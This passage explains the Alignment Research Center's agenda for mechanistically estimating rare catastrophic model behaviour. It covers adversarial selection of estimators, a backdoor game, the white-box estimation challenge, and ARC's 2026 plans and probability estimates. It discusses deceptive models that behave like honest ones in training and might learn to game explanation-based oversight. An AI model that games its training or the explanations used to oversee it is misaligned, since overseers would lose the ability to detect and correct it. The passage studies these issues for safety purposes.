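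ARC can't require the estimator to be accurate in every context. If the context can be any computer program, the estimator would have to predict the average output of even the most inscrutable program, using an explanation written before anyone chose the program. ARC therefore asks for accuracy only on questions that nobody selected adversarially. But its safety plan includes a search for input distributions that lead to catastrophe, and that search may end up in the contexts where the estimator is least reliable. The random trigger in ARC's backdoor game raises the same concern.

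The train-and-explain version partly deals with adversarial selection of the model. The estimator is chosen first, then the training algorithm, then the explaining algorithm, so the guarantee has to hold even for a training algorithm designed to exploit the estimator, provided that the explaining algorithm can depend on the training algorithm. This covers a final check on a finished model. It doesn't settle the case where developers train the model to lower the estimate, because the explanations then become part of the training process. The principle implies that this new process has a suitable explaining algorithm, but that may not be the one the developers used.

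A commenter asked Christiano why a model that games its training would not learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answered that an ordinary training objective depends only on what the model does in training, so a deceptive model can behave exactly like an honest one. He said a mechanistic objective can also depend on how the model would behave outside training, but that ARC would still test any such method against a model that is trying to score well.

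### One failure refutes one estimator

Even if an estimate turned out to be wrong by more than the bound allows, the failure would count only against the estimator that the developers used. The principle is that *some* estimator works, so ARC could replace the estimator or the explaining algorithm and keep the principle. Because the bound is an average, one bad estimate may not refute even that particular estimator.

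In the encryption example, the assumption concerns a particular generator, and a successful distinguisher shows that this generator is bad. Similarly, ARC would have to name an estimator and an explaining algorithm and conjecture that they meet a definite bound. Neyman thinks it is realistic to find a specific verifier that probably satisfies the no-coincidence conjecture, even if nobody could ever prove it.

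A conjecture about a named estimator would be much easier to test than a claim about honesty. A referee could publish networks, collect estimates of their average outputs and compare these with averages over a very large number of runs. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) and the competition platform AIcrowd are already doing this for random networks, with at least $100,000 in prizes, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. AIcrowd describes trained networks as the ultimate goal but "remarkably hard".

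Public tests of this kind become difficult for very rare events. Wu and colleagues used 2^34 samples, about 17 billion, to find the true averages for their main experiments. That many samples would almost certainly include no one-in-10^12 failures. A referee could instead build networks with a hidden failure of known probability, but the usefulness of the result would depend on whether the built-in failures resembled those that training produces by accident.

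### ARC's programme in 2026

Winer describes the current plan as a pipeline in which ARC would monitor training for new structure, convert it into advice for an estimator, estimate the probability of catastrophe on a realistic distribution of inputs, and train the model to reduce that probability. In his view, the work on estimators is easy to divide up, because academics in different fields can each take the kinds of function they know best. ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial example of finding structure and converting it into advice. He writes that continued failure to find one would be "a huge red flag".

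Realistic inputs raise a different difficulty. No formula describes what people type into a chatbot, so this has to be learned from examples, which a mechanistic estimator is not supposed to rely on. Winer argues that ARC can still use examples to learn about the inputs, as long as it analyses the model mechanistically. His reason is that training has optimised the model to look good to people, and possibly to fool them, while nobody has optimised the world's data in this way. He thinks the most neglected question is what the model should be aligned to. The pipeline needs a mathematically defined measure of good outcomes, and ARC has recently spent very little time on this.

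In 2026, Christiano returned to ARC as executive director to work on this agenda, which he describes as two bets. The first, which he thinks is very likely true, is that all computational phenomena have good explanations. The second, riskier bet is that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it. Mathematicians have found and reliably explained thousands of surprising patterns by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent, which finds far more complex patterns, can also find their explanations. He puts the chance of this below 50%.

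A commenter thought this sounded like a bet on P = NP. Christiano replied that the plan might well fail but isn't really related to that question. If P = NP, a computer could efficiently find any short explanation that it could efficiently check, however well hidden. ARC needs to explain only what a training process has found, and it can use the record of that training to do so.

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. These goals include automatically explaining trained models, extending the methods to real-world data, and answering questions that sampling can't. He thinks the work is worth doing at these odds because he sees a 20–30% chance that existing alignment methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman. He estimates that ARC's work over the next few years would reduce the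 overall risk by about 2% in relative terms, for example from 20% to 19.6%. If the approach is going to fail, he sees a significant chance that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months.
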